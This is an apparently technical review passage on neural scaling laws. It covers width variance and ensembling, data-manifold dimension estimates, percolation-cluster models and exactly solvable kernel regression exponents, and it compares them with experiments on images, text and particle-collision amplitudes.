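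Kim's results also show that the coefficient can change while the exponent stays the same. Adding small random biases to the random networks raised the correction to the training error by about 30 per cent at every width. The correction to the test error also depends on how the kernel's fluctuations at test inputs relate to those at training inputs. When Kim left out this relation, the correction moved the predicted test error in the wrong direction for all three populations of test inputs.

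In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou and colleagues modelled their experiments on those of Bahri and colleagues but found exponents of about 0.5, not 1, for both width and data. They trained wide networks on 100 images, and networks with eight units per layer on growing data sets. The exponents were similar on three image collections, even though each point averaged 20 runs. They suggest that different learning rates and initialisations may explain the difference. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and recorded the lowest loss reached during training.

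The disagreement could also come from not subtracting the limiting loss before fitting, a step their paper doesn't describe. But the resulting error in the slope should differ between data sets, so this doesn't easily explain why all three gave about 0.5. Repeating the fits with the limiting loss subtracted would show whether the disagreement is real.

### Averaging networks over initialisations

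An exponent of 1 by itself does not show that random fluctuations cause the gap. A more direct test is ensembling: training several networks from different initial weights and averaging their predictions. Averaging M networks reduces the variance in the formula for the squared error from s/w to s/(Mw), but leaves the term containing the mean shift m unchanged.

Suppose the loss at infinite width is 0.1, and at a width of 100 the variance adds 0.02 and the mean shift adds 0.002. A single network then has a loss of 0.122, an ensemble of four has 0.107, and a very large ensemble has 0.102. At a width of 1,000, a single network has a loss of 0.1022 and a very large ensemble has 0.1002. Ensembling removes most of the gap to the infinite-width loss, and the remainder still falls as 1/w. If the small networks all fail to fit the same detail of the target, their average also fails to fit it, and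 ensembling reduces the loss only slightly.

In solvable linear models, Atanasov and colleagues separate the sources of error by averaging over 20 initialisations and 20 training sets. They call the scaling variance-dominated when variance causes more than half of the test error. Ensembling removes the variance due to initialisation. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) reports a similar result for deep networks that learn polynomials. With enough data, all the finite networks did worse than the infinite-width limit because of variance over initialisations.

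Geiger, Jacot and colleagues found that averaging networks of moderate size gives nearly the accuracy of a very wide network. For a fixed compute budget, they recommend an ensemble of networks slightly larger than N*. Very close to N*, the fluctuations are too large for averaging to be useful.

Ensembling helps little when variance is already small. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) tested ensembles of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, after two passes through the ImageNet photographs. The curves of loss against width were almost identical for ensembles of three, four and five networks. Averaging three networks still leaves a third of the original variance, so this remaining variance must have contributed little to the loss.

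Ensembling also removes the scatter that persists at infinite width. An ensemble of finite networks can therefore have a lower loss than a single infinitely wide one, so a lower loss after averaging does not prove that the width gap was due to variance. A fair comparison uses either ensembles of the same size at different widths or networks whose initial output is set to zero.

Training time complicates the test further. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) describes ensembles of eight convolutional networks at each width, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Ensembles of wider networks still learned faster. In the theory, this is because the average kernel shifts with width, which changes the learning rate by order 1/w, and averaging does not remove this shift. The wider networks also had higher variance at any given step because they were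 further along in training. At equal training accuracy, they had lower variance, as expected.

Ensembling could also help with the MIST chemistry models, for which Wadell and colleagues inferred variance-limited scaling. If their interpretation is right, averaging the predictions of several retrained copies of a small model should bring its loss much closer to that of a large one. Testing this on the smallest models would take little compute.

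## Does the geometry of the data set the exponent?

The best-known explanation for why the bottleneck's exponent varies between data sets is the geometry of the data. An image has thousands of coordinates, one for each pixel and colour, but the images that occur in practice may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it locally. If the error depends on how densely the training examples cover this surface, the exponent should be proportional to 1/d.

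Experiments in which researchers control d support this dependence. The usual formula, 4/d, is less reliable, and nobody has a trustworthy value of d for text.

### What the theorem guarantees

If D examples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface of fixed size, each accounts for about 1/D of the surface, a patch about D^(−1/d) across. The distance from a new point to the nearest training example therefore shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples.

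Bahri and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss. They assume that the network f equals the target function F at every training example, and that the loss is zero wherever f equals F. They also assume that f, F and the loss are Lipschitz, which means that each has a maximum rate of change. Call these rates K_f, K_F and K_L. If x̂ is the training example nearest to a test point x, then f and F agree at x̂ and can only drift apart at a limited rate on the way to x:

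loss at x ≤ K_L · |f(x) − F(x)| ≤ K_L · (K_f + K_F) · |x − x̂|

Averaging over test points and training sets gives a test loss of at most a constant times D^(−1/d), so the exponent α_D is at least 1/d. The same proof works for model size with unlimited data if a model with N parameters can match the target at N randomly chosen points.

The assumptions are demanding. The targets must be free of noise, because a network that fits noisy labels exactly does not equal F at the training points. K_f must also stay bounded as the dataset grows. A network that swings sharply between training examples could violate this, and the bound would then be of little use.

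### From a bound to an estimate

The lower bound of 1/d is too loose to predict the exponent. To estimate it, Bahri and colleagues assume that all the functions involved are smooth and expand the loss around the nearest training example. The loss is zero there and cannot be negative, so the expansion has no linear term and starts at some power n of the distance, with n at least 2. The test loss then falls as D^(−n/d).

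If the network has only the right value at each example, its error grows in proportion to the distance from the example, so the squared error grows as the distance squared and n = 2. If it also has the right slope, the error grows as the distance squared, so the squared error grows as the fourth power and n = 4. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones, compute piecewise linear functions, so 4/d is a natural guess for their exponent. However, no theorem here guarantees that training finds the right slopes.

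The guess came from an argument about parameters in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020). Cutting a d-dimensional unit cube into small cubes of side s gives s^(−d) of them. A model that stores one constant for each small cube has N = s^(−d) parameters and an error proportional to s, so its squared error falls as s², or N^(−2/d). With a linear function in each small cube, the error is proportional to s², so the squared error falls as s⁴, or N^(−4/d). The excess cross-entropy has the same exponent because it is also quadratic in small errors.

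A ReLU network can have many more linear pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust them independently, so Sharma and Kaplan assume that the number of parameters, N, sets the resolution. They describe the step from cubes to networks as a conjecture. They also expect 4/d to be exact only for generic targets, since a simpler target could give a larger exponent.

| Quantity | d = 8 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
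| Proved lower bound on the exponent, 1/d | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Estimate if only the values are right, 2/d | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Estimate if the slopes are right too, 4/d | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Increase in data that halves the loss, at 4/d | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| Increase in data that halves the spacing | 256 times | about 1.1 trillion times |
| Spacing of a million examples in a unit cube, D^(−1/d) | 0.18 | 0.71 |

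Sharma and Kaplan use the slow change in spacing to explain why power laws persist over so many orders of magnitude. In high dimensions, even an enormous increase in scale reduces the spacing only slightly, so nothing abrupt should happen.

The same numbers also weaken the derivation, which assumes that neighbours are close together. With a million examples in 40 dimensions, the patches are 0.71 times as wide as the whole cube, so fewer than two fit along each axis. With a trillion examples, they are still half as wide as the cube. An expansion in small distances has little justification at these widths, even if the measured exponent is 0.1.

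### Tests in which the dimension is under control

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training student networks of many sizes to imitate a teacher network with fixed random weights, using unlimited fresh inputs. They varied the dimension by switching off all but k of the teacher's 20 inputs, with k between 2 and 19. For both squared error and cross-entropy, 4/α_N was close to the dimension measured in the students' last hidden layer. This dimension was usually a little below k, so the exponents were somewhat larger than 4/k. Bahri and colleagues varied the amount of data instead of network size, with inputs of two to nine dimensions, and again found exponents close to 4/d.

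The theory also passed two narrower tests. The first used the p-th power of the absolute error as the loss. The exponent should then be 2p/d, and the measured exponent matched this in a task with d of about 7. In the second, the target was a sum of functions of separate inputs. With three functions of three inputs each, the data are nine-dimensional, but a student network can learn each function in a separate part of the network. The exponent should therefore be about 4/3 instead of the 4/9 expected for nine dimensions, and the experiment confirmed this. So the exponent depends on the structure of the target as well as on the dimension of the data.

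Particle physics offers real targets, unlike artificial random teachers, and their dimension follows from the laws of motion. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the squared amplitude of a particle collision, which determines how likely a given outcome is. Each outgoing particle has three components of momentum, and conservation of energy and momentum removes four degrees of freedom, so n outgoing particles give d = 3n − 4. The calculated targets have almost no noise, so the irreducible loss is close to zero. The results below are for fully connected networks with about a million parameters, on eleven kinds of collision.

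| Outgoing particles | d | 4/d | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.72 and 2.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.23 to 1.93 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

This is strong evidence that the data affect the exponent. The exponent fell as the dimension rose, while the type and size of network stayed the same and there was almost no irreducible loss to distort the fits.

However, 4/d is a poor estimate of the exponent. From five dimensions upwards, the measured exponents are 1.5 to 2.4 times as large, and 8/d would fit the eight-dimensional collisions better. Bahl and colleagues treat 4/d as a lower bound and suggest that the networks capture some of the target's curvature around each example, which would make n larger than 4. For one eight-dimensional collision, two training runs that took little compute gave an exponent of 0.94, which correctly predicted that a loss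 of 0.001 would take about 17,000 examples. Using 4/d would have given an estimate of 560,000.

Dimension also doesn't explain all of the variation. The five kinds of collision with d = 5 have exponents from 1.23 to 1.93. Part of this spread may come from preprocessing, since the networks with the highest exponent learned the raw amplitudes and the others learned logarithms.

The exponent for one two-particle collision that produces a W and a Z boson is 1.72, below the supposed minimum of 2. Bahl and colleagues attribute this to sharp peaks in the amplitude when particles scatter almost straight forwards or backwards. Near such a peak, a network may fail to learn even the local slope. The exponent is still well above the proved bound of 1/d, which is 0.5 here.

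### Images, labels and noise

The evidence from images is mixed. Sharma and Kaplan trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that 4/α_N matched the measured dimension well. On three other image collections, the power laws were less clear. They also cite published values for stronger networks on CIFAR-10, an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, which fit 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan don't consider this comparison clean, because the two values come from different networks and the exponent is for the error rate. Bahri and colleagues compared data exponents with dimensions across standard image sets and found the relationship "less clear" than for teachers and students.

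Bahri and colleagues then changed the data while keeping the same residual network. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs, into fewer, broader ones. The loss depended on the number of classes, but the exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images strongly affected the exponent. They suggest that the network learns the geometry of the images largely independently of the labels.

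That interpretation fits the second experiment, because independent noise in every pixel adds dimensions to the data. But noise also makes some images ambiguous, which raises the irreducible loss. If the fit omits that loss, the measured exponent is lower.

The result for merged classes is harder to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's definition of the manifold, which includes only the features that matter for the task. Telling animals from vehicles could require fewer features than telling a beaver from an otter, and fewer features would mean a larger exponent. Either the network kept the finer features or the dimension did not control the exponent. Measuring the dimension after each merger would help decide between these explanations.

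### What is the dimension of text?

Text consists of discrete tokens, so it has no continuous surface whose dimension can be measured directly. Researchers instead measure the dimension of activations, the vectors that a trained network computes from the text. This changes the question, because that dimension depends on the network as well as the data.

A common method compares the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If points are evenly spread over a small region of a d-dimensional surface, the share of points whose second neighbour is less than μ times as far away as the first is

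1 − μ^(−d)

Half the points therefore have a ratio below 2^(1/d), which is 1.09 for d = 8 and only 1.017 for d = 40. The ratios bunch together as d rises, so high dimensions become harder to tell apart. Sharma and Kaplan found the method fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but less reliable above that, where it usually gave too low a value. A revised version of their paper, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), also explains why principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for flat directions, isn't enough. A winding curve has one dimension but may need many flat directions to contain it.

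Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 for the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, using the last token from each of 10,000 texts. If α = 4/d, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would require a dimension of about 53, so the measurement is consistent with the inequality α ≥ 4/d but not with the equality. The discrepancy is larger if one uses only the part of the loss above the irreducible loss, as the theory requires, because the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 corresponds to a dimension of about 11. When Sharma and Kaplan instead used 1,024 tokens from a single passage, they measured a dimension of about 7. They concluded that a single dimension may not describe text well.

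Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, reported closer agreement between theory and experiment. They proved that when a transformer learns a Lipschitz function on a d-dimensional manifold with squared error, the data exponent is at least 2/(2 + d) and the parameter exponent is at least 2/d. The data result assumes that training finds the best possible fit and that the network grows at a suitable rate with the data. They also trained 125-million-parameter language models on web text, database code and Tiny Stories, a set of simple synthetic stories. The measured data exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of 2/(2 + d).

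This agreement depends on a dimension of about 16 for web text. Sharma and Kaplan found more than 90 with a network of nearly the same size, and with d = 90 the formula gives 0.022, which removes the agreement. The sampling may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. Havrilla and Liao took 32 tokens from each document, so a token's nearest neighbours could come from the same document, and Sharma and Kaplan's results for a single passage show that the dimension within one text can be low.

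Havrilla and Liao also left the irreducible loss out of their fits, although their theorem concerns an error that can fall to zero. Because simple stories are more predictable than web pages, this omission could flatten the fitted curve less for stories, even if both kinds of text had the same true exponent. The ranking they found, with Tiny Stories steepest and web text shallowest, could therefore reflect either a real difference in exponents or the omission.

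Eliminating d from their two formulas gives α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), which can be checked without estimating the dimension. For the original Chinchilla fit, this gives α_D = 0.25, not far from the reported 0.28. For the refitted values, it gives 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37.

### A task without a surface

Modular addition poses a more basic problem for the theory. The task is to find the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers is divided by a prime p. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, trained two-layer networks on half of the p² possible pairs and tested them on the other half, for eight primes from 23 to 113 and widths from 8 to 128.

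Power-law fits gave exponents from 2.87 to 4.20, rising by about half from the smallest prime to the largest. The manifold argument does not explain this rise, and it would predict an exponent of 2 if we set d = 2 because there are two inputs. A loss that falls exponentially with width fitted better, explaining 98 to 99 per cent of the variation at each prime, compared with 86 to 91 per cent for a power law with the same kind of floor.

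In the exact solution to the task, the network places the p numbers at points so symmetrical that a rotation can carry any point to any other. The ratio of neighbour distances is then the same everywhere, so the usual estimator of dimension has no variation to fit. Adding a little noise to the points gives an estimate, but one that is inversely proportional to the size of the noise. In one trained network, the same estimator gave a dimension of 68 for vectors with 64 coordinates.

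These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns smooth functions on a surface with ever finer detail to resolve. Modular addition has one exact rule, and a network that has learned it has nothing left to refine. But the experiment shows that fitting a power law and estimating a dimension can each give a plausible number even when neither a power law nor a dimension describes the problem.

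Kam and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark in which a network learned a function of one variable. The parameter exponent was 1, whereas the 4/d formula gives 4. This is more direct evidence against 4/d than modular addition is, because the input is continuous and one-dimensional. The exponent still meets the proved bound of 1/d.

### Many clusters instead of one surface

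A language model writes sonnets, computer code and chess moves, and training on one may not help much with another. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, therefore replaced the single surface with clusters of similar examples. This model of the data comes from percolation theory, the study of how randomly filled cells on a grid join up. Each filled cell is a possible input, and neighbouring filled cells belong to the same cluster. A single function gives the right outputs for all the inputs in a cluster.

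If only a few cells are filled, the clusters are small and separate. Above a critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and Brill identifies this case with the manifold theory. At the critical density, clusters of all sizes coexist. On a grid with six or more dimensions, percolation theory predicts that every large cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4 and that the k-th largest cluster contains a share of the data proportional to k^(−2).

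The data exponent follows from these shares. A random sample of D examples is likely to include a cluster only if its share is at least about 1/D, so the sample contains roughly the √D largest clusters. The shares of the remaining clusters add up to about 1/√D, so if the network quickly learns any cluster it has seen, the loss falls as D^(−1/2).

The relevant measure of model size is the number M of independent adjustable units that a model can assign wherever they help most. The model can cover about M clusters, and the remaining clusters have a total share of about 1/M, so the exponent is 1. A ReLU network is a borderline case because its exponent within each four-dimensional cluster, 4/d, is also 1.

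In this theory, geometry produces a nearly universal exponent. α_D is 1/2 whenever the clusters are easy enough to learn and the data's original dimension is at least six. Brill compares this with the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.37 and suggests that language models could still use data more efficiently.

The comparison for model size is less informative, since nobody knows how many independent units a transformer has. If the number grows in proportion to the parameters, the exponent is 1. If it grows in proportion to layer width, Brill gets 0.39 for the Chinchilla models, close to the measured 0.35. This match gives the theory little support, because the theory also allows an exponent of 1.

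The experimental support is also limited. Brill simulated the clusters and found that both scaling laws matched the predictions, but the learner was a nearest-neighbour method, not a neural network, and it had access to each example's cluster and the distances between examples within each cluster. The model also does not imply that real data are at the critical density. Brill expects them to be because people choose data sets worth learning from, and data look random far below that density and have too many dimensions to learn efficiently far above it.

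### Choosing the examples

The manifold and percolation arguments both assume that the training examples are a random sample. Selecting the examples can break this assumption, and Brill notes that removing examples from large clusters might improve on the power law. Ben Sorscher and colleagues studied such selection in a 2022 paper on data pruning, the practice of discarding less useful examples before training. Kam and colleagues cite that paper as a precedent for exponential scaling, and they attribute its exponential scaling to a change in the effective distribution of the data.

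In the percolation model, selecting training examples could change the data exponent. Most examples in a random sample come from the largest clusters. If someone instead picked one example from each of the D largest clusters, the clusters left out would have a total share of about 1/D, compared with about 1/√D for a random sample of D examples. Where one example is enough to learn a cluster, the data exponent would double from 1/2 to 1. This selection would require a much larger pool of examples, because the D-th largest cluster has a share of only about 1/D², so finding it takes about D² random examples.

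## What do exactly solvable wide models show?

The geometric argument assumes how well a network approximates the target between training examples, but researchers can calculate this for very wide networks in the lazy regime. The exponents then depend on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay and how fast the target's power decays along the kernel's eigenvectors. Neither rate is universal, but any two combinations of network and data with the same two rates have the same exponents.

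### From a wide network to a regression formula

In an infinitely wide lazy network, the neural tangent kernel averages over infinitely many units, so it is the same for every random draw of the initial weights. If the network's output starts at zero, gradient descent on the squared error gives the same predictions as regression with that fixed kernel.

A finite network resembles a random-feature model because it has one gradient feature per parameter, and these features vary with the initial weights. The resemblance is approximate because the features are not independent. A deep network of width w has on the order of w² features, but its kernel fluctuates as if it averaged over only w independent ones.

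To calculate the error, one splits the target into modes, one for each eigenvector of the kernel. Mode k has eigenvalue λ_k, proportional to k^(−b), and contributes p_k, proportional to k^(−a), to the target's mean square, where the spectrum exponent b and the target exponent a both exceed 1. A larger a makes the target easier to learn, because more of its mean square comes from the first few modes.

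The regression minimises the mean squared training error plus δ times the sum of the squared weights, where δ is the explicit ridge. With only D examples, it behaves on average as if it had unlimited data and a larger ridge, κ. This effective ridge solves

κ · [1 − (1/D) Σ λ_k/(λ_k + κ)] = δ

On average the model learns a share λ_k/(λ_k + κ) of mode k. The share is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above κ and close to 0 for eigenvalues far below it. If there is no explicit ridge, the bracket must be zero, so

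Σ λ_k/(λ_k + κ) = D

The learned shares add up to the number of examples. Each new example lets the model learn roughly one more mode, so κ must fall.

For power-law eigenvalues, replacing the sum by an integral gives κ = (c/D)^b, where c depends only on b. For b = 1.5, c is about 2.42. With a thousand examples, κ is about 0.00012, and roughly the first 410 modes have eigenvalues above it. With ten thousand examples, about 4,100 modes have eigenvalues above κ.

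The average test error, not counting the noise in the test labels themselves, is

error = [ Σ p_k · (κ/(λ_k + κ))² + σ²γ ] / (1 − γ), with γ = (1/D) Σ (λ_k/(λ_k + κ))²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. In the absence of label noise, γ is the share of the error that comes from the random choice of training set. Without an explicit ridge, γ settles at 1 − 1/b as the data grow, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) changes the coefficient but not the exponent.

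### The exponents for data and width

Without noise or an explicit ridge, the error has two parts. The modes below κ remain unlearned, and their total power falls as D^(−(a−1)). The modes above κ are almost learned, but the effective ridge shrinks each one slightly. For the strongest modes, this leaves an error proportional to κ², which falls as D^(−2b). The slower of the two sets the exponent:

α_D = min(a − 1, 2b)

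If width is the bottleneck and data are unlimited, κ solves the same equation with w in place of D. The share of a mode's power that remains is now κ/(λ_k + κ), without the square. The additional error is variance over random draws of the features. The strongest modes therefore leave an error proportional to κ, which falls as w^(−b), and

α_w = min(a − 1, b)

Suppose first that a and b are both 1.5. The scaling exponents for examples and features are then both 0.5, so ten times as many of either cuts the error by a factor of about three. The target exponent equals the spectrum exponent whenever the target is a random combination of the model's own features, with weights that are equally large on average. Bahri and colleagues studied this teacher–student setting and found that both scaling exponents equal b − 1.

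They trace the agreement to a duality between data and features. With unlimited data, the error depends on how much of the target lies outside the span of w random features. With unlimited features, the kernel method reconstructs the target from D random training points. Exchanging features and training points turns one formula into the other, even at sizes where neither curve is yet a power law. Bahri and colleagues saw the same symmetry on CIFAR-10 images, using features from EfficientNet-B5, an image classifier pretrained on other photographs. The loss followed the same curve whether they varied the number of features or the number of examples, both with little regularisation and with a tuned amount.

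If b stays at 1.5 and a rises to 3, the data exponent becomes 2 and the width exponent 1.5. Ten times as many examples then cut the error 100-fold, but ten times as many features cut it only 32-fold. The exponents differ whenever a is greater than b + 1. According to Atanasov and colleagues, this is also the condition under which the kernel method can represent the target with weights whose squares have a finite sum. The duality of exponents therefore fails for targets that the kernel can represent in this way.

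### Label noise and the ridge

If the training labels contain noise and there is no explicit ridge, the noise term does not fall as the training set grows. Since γ tends to 1 − 1/b, the term tends to (b − 1)σ², which is half the noise variance when b = 1.5. The model learns new modes as fast as new examples arrive, so the number of examples per mode does not grow and the noise is not averaged out any further.

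An explicit ridge limits the number of learned modes, K. Each learned mode then acts like one fitted parameter and adds an error of about σ²/D, for a total of σ²K/D. The unlearned modes add an error of about K^(−(a−1)). The sum is smallest when the two parts are of similar size, which happens when K grows as D^(1/a), and the error then falls as

D^(−(a−1)/a)

This holds as long as a − 1 is at most 2b. For a = 3 the exponent is 2/3, compared with 2 in the noise-free case. With a million examples, the model learns on the order of a hundred modes with the best ridge and about 400,000 without a ridge. An easier target raises the exponent towards the parametric rate of 1, but the exponent never reaches it.

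Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, used this difference to explain why classical statistics gave an exponent of (a − 1)/a while two papers from 2020 gave the much better a − 1. The classical results assumed noisy labels and a tuned ridge, and the newer ones assumed no noise. One of the 2020 papers had instead attributed the gap to the difference between worst-case and typical data. Both exponents can appear in one learning curve, with the steeper one first.

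The steep part can extend to large training sets. Without a ridge, it ends roughly when the noise-free error has fallen to σ². If σ is 0.1 and the target's own variance is about 1, that takes on the order of 10 examples for a = 3, but 10,000 for a = b = 1.5. If σ is 0.01, the numbers are 100 and 100 million. An experiment on nearly clean labels may therefore measure the noise-free exponent over its whole range, even though the exponent would eventually change with more data.

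The table lists the regimes for an infinitely wide model whose ridge shrinks as D^(−ℓ). Here m = min(a − 1, 2b). The regime names come from Atanasov and colleagues, who recover the four regimes of Cui and colleagues.

| Regime | Explicit ridge | Effect of noise | Data exponent | Value for b = 1.5, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-dominated | Negligible, ℓ > b | Not yet visible | m | 2 |
| Noise-dominated | Negligible, ℓ > b | Limits the error | 0 | 0 |
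| Ridge-dominated | Substantial, ℓ < b | Not yet visible | ℓm/b | 4/3 for ℓ = 1 |
| Noise-mitigated | Substantial, ℓ < b | Limits the error | 1 − ℓ/b | 1/3 for ℓ = 1 |

The best ridge for noisy labels has ℓ = b/(1 + m), which is 0.5 in the example. A ridge that shrinks more slowly keeps the noise from ever dominating but also slows the learning of new modes. If the ridge does not shrink, the error levels off even on clean labels.

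The same kernel and target can thus produce exponents of 2, 4/3, 2/3, 1/3 or 0. Bahri and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, so two laboratories training neural networks with the same architecture on the same data could measure different exponents because they regularise differently.

The noise term is simpler when width is the bottleneck. Without a ridge, it is σ² · (w/D)/(1 − w/D), which doesn't depend on the kernel or the target and falls as 1/D once the examples far outnumber the features.

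### Predicting learning curves on real data

Cui and colleagues tested these predictions on three data sets. The tasks were to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, to tell T-shirts from coats in Fashion-MNIST, and to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. They added Gaussian noise to the labels and used two standard kernels, a polynomial kernel and a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, whose value falls as the distance between its inputs grows.

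They estimated a and b from the kernel matrix and the labels, without fitting the learning curve. The table gives their estimates in this report's notation.

| Data and kernel | b | a | Predicted α_D without noise | Predicted α_D with noise and the best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, polynomial | 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, RBF | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, polynomial | 1.3 | 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
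| Superconductors, RBF | 2.7 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Without ridge regularisation, the predicted slopes agreed well with the learning curves on the two image datasets. Strong label noise produced the expected plateau, and on Fashion-MNIST one curve followed the noise-free slope before levelling off at the plateau.

The test with a tuned ridge is less decisive because the two predicted exponents differ by only 0.05 to 0.1. That difference was too small to detect in the superconductor curves, and the Fashion-MNIST curves stayed in the noise-free regime. The estimates of a and b also depend somewhat on how the power laws are fitted. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) reports a similar crossover for classifiers, including one trained on MNIST with an RBF kernel.

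In all four rows a − 1 is well below b, so the theory predicts equal exponents for data and width. Bahri and colleagues also found that real CIFAR-10 labels gave smaller exponents than random teachers with the same fixed kernels, so real labels are hard for such kernels to learn. The duality may therefore rarely fail in image classification. It is more likely to fail for the smooth collision amplitudes that Bahl and colleagues studied.

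In the two MNIST rows, changing the kernel raised b from 1.2 to 1.65 but lowered the predicted exponent only from 0.36 to 0.32. When a − 1 is below 2b, the noise-free data exponent does not depend on the spectrum exponent b. A lazy network's architecture can then affect the exponent only through the kernel's eigenvectors, which determine how the target's power divides among the modes.

### Recovering the geometric exponent

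Power-law eigenvalues have so far been an assumption of the theory. One explanation for them is based on smoothness and geometry. If a kernel has s continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional surface, its kth largest eigenvalue falls at least as fast as k^(−(1+s/d)).

Bahri and colleagues illustrate this with a torus, a surface that wraps around in each of its d directions. If the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, its eigenvectors are waves. About n^d waves have a frequency of at most n, so the k-th wave in order of frequency has a frequency of about k^(1/d). For the kernel to have s derivatives, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency n must fall at least as fast as n^(−(d+s)), so the k-th eigenvalue must fall at least as fast as k^(−(1+s/d)).

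If the kernel is no smoother than this requires, b = 1 + s/d. For a random target, with a = b, the data exponent is then s/d. This is the same inverse dependence on dimension that the geometric argument gives, but deriving it here requires no assumption about the nearest training example.

The same counting shows that if the target has exactly t mean-square derivatives, a is about 1 + 2t/d, and the data exponent is 2t/d until it reaches the ceiling of 2b. One derivative gives 2/d and two give 4/d, matching the two estimates from the geometric argument. In the kernel theory, however, the numerator depends on the smoothness of the target rather than on the shape of the network's linear pieces, as in the geometric argument. A smoother target would have an exponent above 4/d, as most of the particle-collision amplitudes did.

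High dimensions are a problem here too, because in 40 dimensions the number of waves grows so fast with frequency that a realistic data set would resolve only the lowest few frequencies. At those frequencies, the eigenvalues fall into large groups of equal values instead of following a steady power law.

Grouped eigenvalues can produce a very different learning curve. Atanasov and colleagues calculated the curve for a spectrum with 10 eigenvalues of 1, 100 of 0.01 and 10,000 of 0.00001, and a target that had larger weights on the weaker groups. The test error rose and fell repeatedly as the data grew, even without label noise, because the modes that the model could not yet learn acted like noise. In the extreme case where all M eigenvalues are equal, D examples leave a share 1 − D/M of the target unlearned, so this share falls linearly to zero at D = M instead of following a power law.

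### Where the power law in the spectrum comes from, and where it ends

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the spectrum instead of deriving it from geometry. They used CIFAR-10 images and passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and converted the passages to vectors with the embedding table of the language model GPT-2. In both datasets, the eigenvalues of the covariance followed a power law from about the tenth onwards. No gap in the spectrum separated a few informative directions from noise, so each further direction captured a little more of the variation.

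The power law in the eigenvalues stopped at the number of examples or the number of input coordinates, whichever was smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 coordinates, so linear regression on the pixels could learn at most 3,072 directions. Multiplying the pixels by a larger random matrix does not help, because it only adds eigenvalues of zero. Maloney and colleagues found that applying a ReLU after the multiplication extends the power law well past 3,072, up to the number of features or examples. In this account, a nonlinear network adds enough directions for the loss to keep following a power law.

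Their solvable model describes this by giving each data point M hidden variables, whose variances follow a power law. The target is a random linear function of these variables, and the learner sees w random linear combinations of them. If M is much larger than both D and w, the loss falls as a power of the smaller of the two, with exponent b − 1. With suitable regularisation, the best use of resources is to increase data and features in equal proportion, as in the Chinchilla results.

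The power law ends once D or w exceeds M, because the data contain only M latent directions. If both exceed M, the formulas of Atanasov and colleagues show that a model without a ridge recovers the target exactly from clean labels. With noisy labels, the remaining error is σ² · (M/D)/(1 − M/D), so the exponent changes to 1 and the total loss levels off at the label noise. Maloney and colleagues knew of no language-model experiment that had reached this point and left open how large M is for text or images.

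They count the lack of universality among their main results, since data with a different spectrum give a different exponent. The theory still allows a narrower kind of universality, in which many architectures preserve the spectrum exponent of their input data. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved a result of this kind for a single random layer.

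Their theorem concerns Gaussian inputs whose covariance has eigenvalues proportional to k^(−b). The layer multiplies the inputs by a random Gaussian matrix and applies a polynomial of degree q to each result. With high probability, nearly all the eigenvalues of the layer's outputs are then of order

(log^(q−1)(k + 1)/k)^b

The polynomial leaves the spectrum exponent b unchanged and adds only a logarithmic factor. When q is at least 2, there can also be more outputs than inputs, up to nearly the q-th power of the number of inputs. This proves for polynomials the extension of the power law that Maloney and colleagues had observed with ReLUs. Paquette and colleagues have no proof for ReLUs, but in their simulations the larger eigenvalues again decayed with the input's exponent.

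The logarithmic factor matters more at realistic sizes than the theorem might suggest. With b = 1.31 and polynomials of degree 2 or 3, power-law fits to eigenvalues 11 to 200 gave exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. For a random target, the loss exponent is b − 1, so these fits would give a value between 0.06 and 0.17 instead of 0.31. An exponent that is the same for every activation in the limit can therefore still differ severalfold between activations in any feasible experiment.

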